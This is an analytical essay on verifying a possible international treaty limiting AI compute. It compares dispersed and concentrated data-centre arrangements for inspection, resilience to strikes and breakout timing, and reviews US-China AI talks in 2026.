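The threat would be least credible against the United States and China, the states that matter most. Scher and colleagues cite the computer worm Stuxnet, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China do. A promise not to retaliate would probably mean little once bombs had fallen on American or Chinese soil. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*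 also lists cyber and physical attacks among the possible responses to a serious violation, but it stresses that they would harm both sides and ideally would never happen.

The threat also gives states a reason to hide chips. A state that joined the treaty would give its rivals a complete list of its data centres and then depend on their judgement of what counted as credible evidence. It might keep a small secret reserve of chips as a precaution, even if it had no plan to use them for training.

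An attack would also have to come early, because destroying the chips achieves little once a state has trained a model and stored copies elsewhere. But the evidence of a violation is likely to be weakest during training.

The draft's procedure for settling doubts could make a confrontation more likely. Every member of an executive council would have to agree to an inspection of a suspected site, and the council would at first consist only of the United States and China. Each could therefore block inspections of its own sites, leaving the other with only its own intelligence, economic sanctions and the threat of force. START gave each side a yearly quota of inspections that the host could not block, and a compute treaty would need something similar.

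### Verifying chips where they are

Two other proposals try to verify compute without first concentrating it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers any collection of thousands of high-end chips under one owner, even if the chips are spread across many sites. A state with 50,000 chips in 50 towns would have to declare them as if they were in one building. The paper leaves out smaller collections because checking them would mean intruding on ordinary computer users. It suggests the threshold might in practice be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips.

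According to the paper, the search for undeclared clusters is one of several checks that all have to work. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest check. For dispersed compute, that is probably the search for small undeclared sites. The paper also argues that verification is unlikely to hold back a given AI capability forever, because chips and software keep improving, but that it offers a way to learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before those models spread.

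The paper only briefly discusses the danger that a list of data centres could become a list of targets. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and suggests deterrence and physical shielding as protection. The comparison fits silos better than mobile missiles, which could leave their bases in a crisis.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors cannot check only large data centres. The report also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

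Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that states could after about five years of serious effort. States would install single-purpose verification devices in their data centres. They would also build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could analyse sensitive records without revealing them to inspectors.

These devices would suit dispersed compute better than the draft treaty does, because they could go wherever the chips are. But a state with 50 sites would need devices at all of them, and its rival would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with any of them. The owner would also worry that the devices might reveal a site's location or give an enemy a way to disrupt it.

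Scher was also among the Oxford report's many authors, so the two proposals may differ more on timing than on technology. If states wanted strict limits immediately, inspectors would have to work on site, which favours having few sites. If states could wait several years for reliable devices, they could allow more sites. But they would keep buying chips while they waited, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments may start building large secret facilities once they see how much AI matters to their security.

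### A worked regime for dispersed compute

Suppose a treaty lets a state keep 500,000 H100-equivalents. The state puts 10,000 at each of 50 sites, with ten sites in each of five declared zones. Each zone covers at most 125,000 square kilometres, the limit for a deployment area under START. Monitors count new chips at the packaging plants, and a register lists every chip. The state seals the 50 addresses using the method designed for North Korea's nuclear sites, and inspectors draw ten of them at random each year.

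| Measure | What it verifies | What it tells an attacker | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 500,000, with 10,000 at each site | Gives inspectors a figure to test | No site holds more than 2% of the chips | The treaty undervalues a new type of chip |
| Five zones | A large data centre outside them is a violation | Where to search | Nobody notices a small site outside the zones |
| Counts at packaging plants | How many new chips exist | Nothing about where they are | Older chips and unmonitored plants escape the count |
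| Chip register | Whether a chip that inspectors find is a permitted one | How many chips are in each zone, if the register lists zones | The owner copies a chip's secret key |
| Sealed addresses | The state has not changed its list | Only the addresses that inspectors open | The list was false from the start |
| Ten random inspections a year | The number of chips at the sites visited | Up to ten addresses a year | The cheating is at only a few sites |

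The production count would depend on access to plants in Taiwan, which might not be a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could let neutral inspectors into TSMC's packaging plants without settling Taiwan's status.

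If the state started with 10% more chips than it declared, counting production would not reveal the extra 50,000, which is enough to fill five more sites of the permitted size.

Location checks based on signal delay would work well with the zones, because they can place a chip inside a circle about the size of a zone. A server in the middle of a roughly circular zone could check whether a chip was in the right zone without learning its address, though the check would be less reliable if the owner could use a radio link.

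Sealing the addresses would give the sites only limited protection. An attacker would have to find the individual sites, because bombing a whole zone would take about 10,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each. Satellites can probably find sites of 10,000 chips unless the owner hides them, so an attacker with several years to search might locate most of the 50 sites without seeing the list.

Inspections would gradually reveal the rest. If inspectors visited ten of the 50 sites at random each year, they would have seen about 34 different sites after five years. But the state could instead use 500 less conspicuous sites of 1,000 chips each, and ten inspections a year would then cover only 2% of them.

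Ten inspections would probably catch cheating at five of the 50 sites but miss it at a single one. A state might also combine methods, putting 25,000 extra chips at declared sites and hiding another 25,000 elsewhere, so that neither breach looked large. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends allowing for this by setting the threshold for each check at, for example, half the overall threshold. If negotiators decided that 50,000 extra chips would be dangerous, each check would have to be able to detect 25,000.

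None of these measures shows what the chips are doing, and a single site could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about three days. To enforce a limit that strict, the regime would also need monitoring devices, or bandwidth limits that inspectors could enforce, at all 50 sites.

### Fifty sites or five

Suppose the state keeps the same 500,000 chips at five sites of 100,000 each. The table assumes ten inspections a year in both cases and chips running at 40% of their rated speed.

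| | 50 sites of 10,000 | Five sites of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites visited in a year | Ten, or 20% | All five, twice each |
| Chance of visiting a particular site in breach | 20% | 100% |
| Inspectors needed for a post of 30 at every site | 1,500 | 150 |
| Successful strikes needed to destroy at least half the chips | 25 | 3 |
| Chips left after 20 successful strikes on known sites | 300,000 | None |
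| Time for one site alone to perform 10²⁷ calculations | About 8 years | About 10 months |
| Time for all sites together, with no losses from slow links | About two months | About two months |

Five sites would be much easier for inspectors to check than 50. Staffing a post the size of the one at Votkinsk at each of five sites would take 150 people in total, half the number of approved monitors that START let each side list. Doing the same at 50 sites would take 1,500 people, five times the number START allowed on the list. The advantage is smaller if inspectors have to count every chip, because each of the five sites would hold ten times as many.

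With 50 small sites instead of five large ones, the state would be much safer from missiles. If it chose five, it could make up some of the difference by defending each one more heavily. For example, if it had 50 air-defence batteries, it could place ten at each large site but only one at each small one. Dispersal would do little against some kinds of sabotage. If all 50 sites used the same management software, one successful cyberattack might shut them all down, and an attack on the power grid could disable several at once.

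The comparison is less clear for breakout. One large site could reach the higher proposed training limit, 10²⁷ calculations, far sooner than one small site. But if the state linked all its sites, the two arrangements would differ only in the time lost exchanging data. Fifty sites would probably lose more time, and if this halved their useful speed, the run would take about four months instead of two.

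But a rival that discovered the breakout would find it harder to stop. If it destroyed three of the five large sites, 200,000 chips would remain and the rest of the run would take two and a half times as long. It would have to destroy 30 of the small sites to cause the same delay. Dispersal would therefore slow a breakout somewhat but make it about ten times as hard to interrupt by force.

The better arrangement depends on the treaty's purpose. If the purpose is to stop all advanced AI development, five sites are better, because inspectors can watch them continuously and other states can disable them. If the treaty sets a high ceiling so that no state gets too far ahead, a hidden increase of a few percent matters less, and governments would probably be more willing to sign if they could protect their chips. Fifty sites would then be reasonable, though inspectors would have to accept a real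 chance of missing small violations.

A state could also combine the two. It might keep 450,000 chips at five large sites and another 50,000 at 50 small sites with 1,000 each. If an attack destroyed the large sites, the state would still have a tenth of its compute for running existing models. The dispersed chips would take about 19 months to reach the higher training limit of 10²⁷ calculations, even with no losses from slow links, so they would be a poor basis for a breakout. They would reach the lower limit of 10²⁴ in about 14 hours, so inspectors would still have to monitor what they were doing.

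### Talks between the United States and China

By late 2026 the United States and China had begun an official dialogue on AI but had not announced any limit on compute or any way to verify one. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. They made the proposal in September, before President Xi Jinping visited the White House.

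Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. American officials have begun using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In its account of the summit, the United States also described a channel for communicating about incidents. China said in its account that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and that AI had to remain under human control.

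War on the Rocks points out that these arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement, so they are not arms control. It compares them to the voluntary steps the United States and the Soviet Union took to reduce the risk of misunderstanding.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China had established their AI dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* reports that he also stressed fundamental differences between the two countries. None of the topics he listed involved counting chips or declaring data centres.

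Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed, when they met in China, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even a written agreement would be very hard to verify, because a satellite or a chip register can't show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it.

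Going further also faces political resistance. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and a treaty with a technical body that could order a state to close data centres would be an obvious example. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and describe a path to it in stages. Early stages would include a secure channel between senior officials, and the new incident channel is a step in that direction. The two governments would then confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centres each year, before agreeing on any limits. A government that feared sabotage would have to give its rival a list of targets before receiving any restraint in return. It might be more willing to begin with regional totals, or with a sealed list that its rival could ask to open later.
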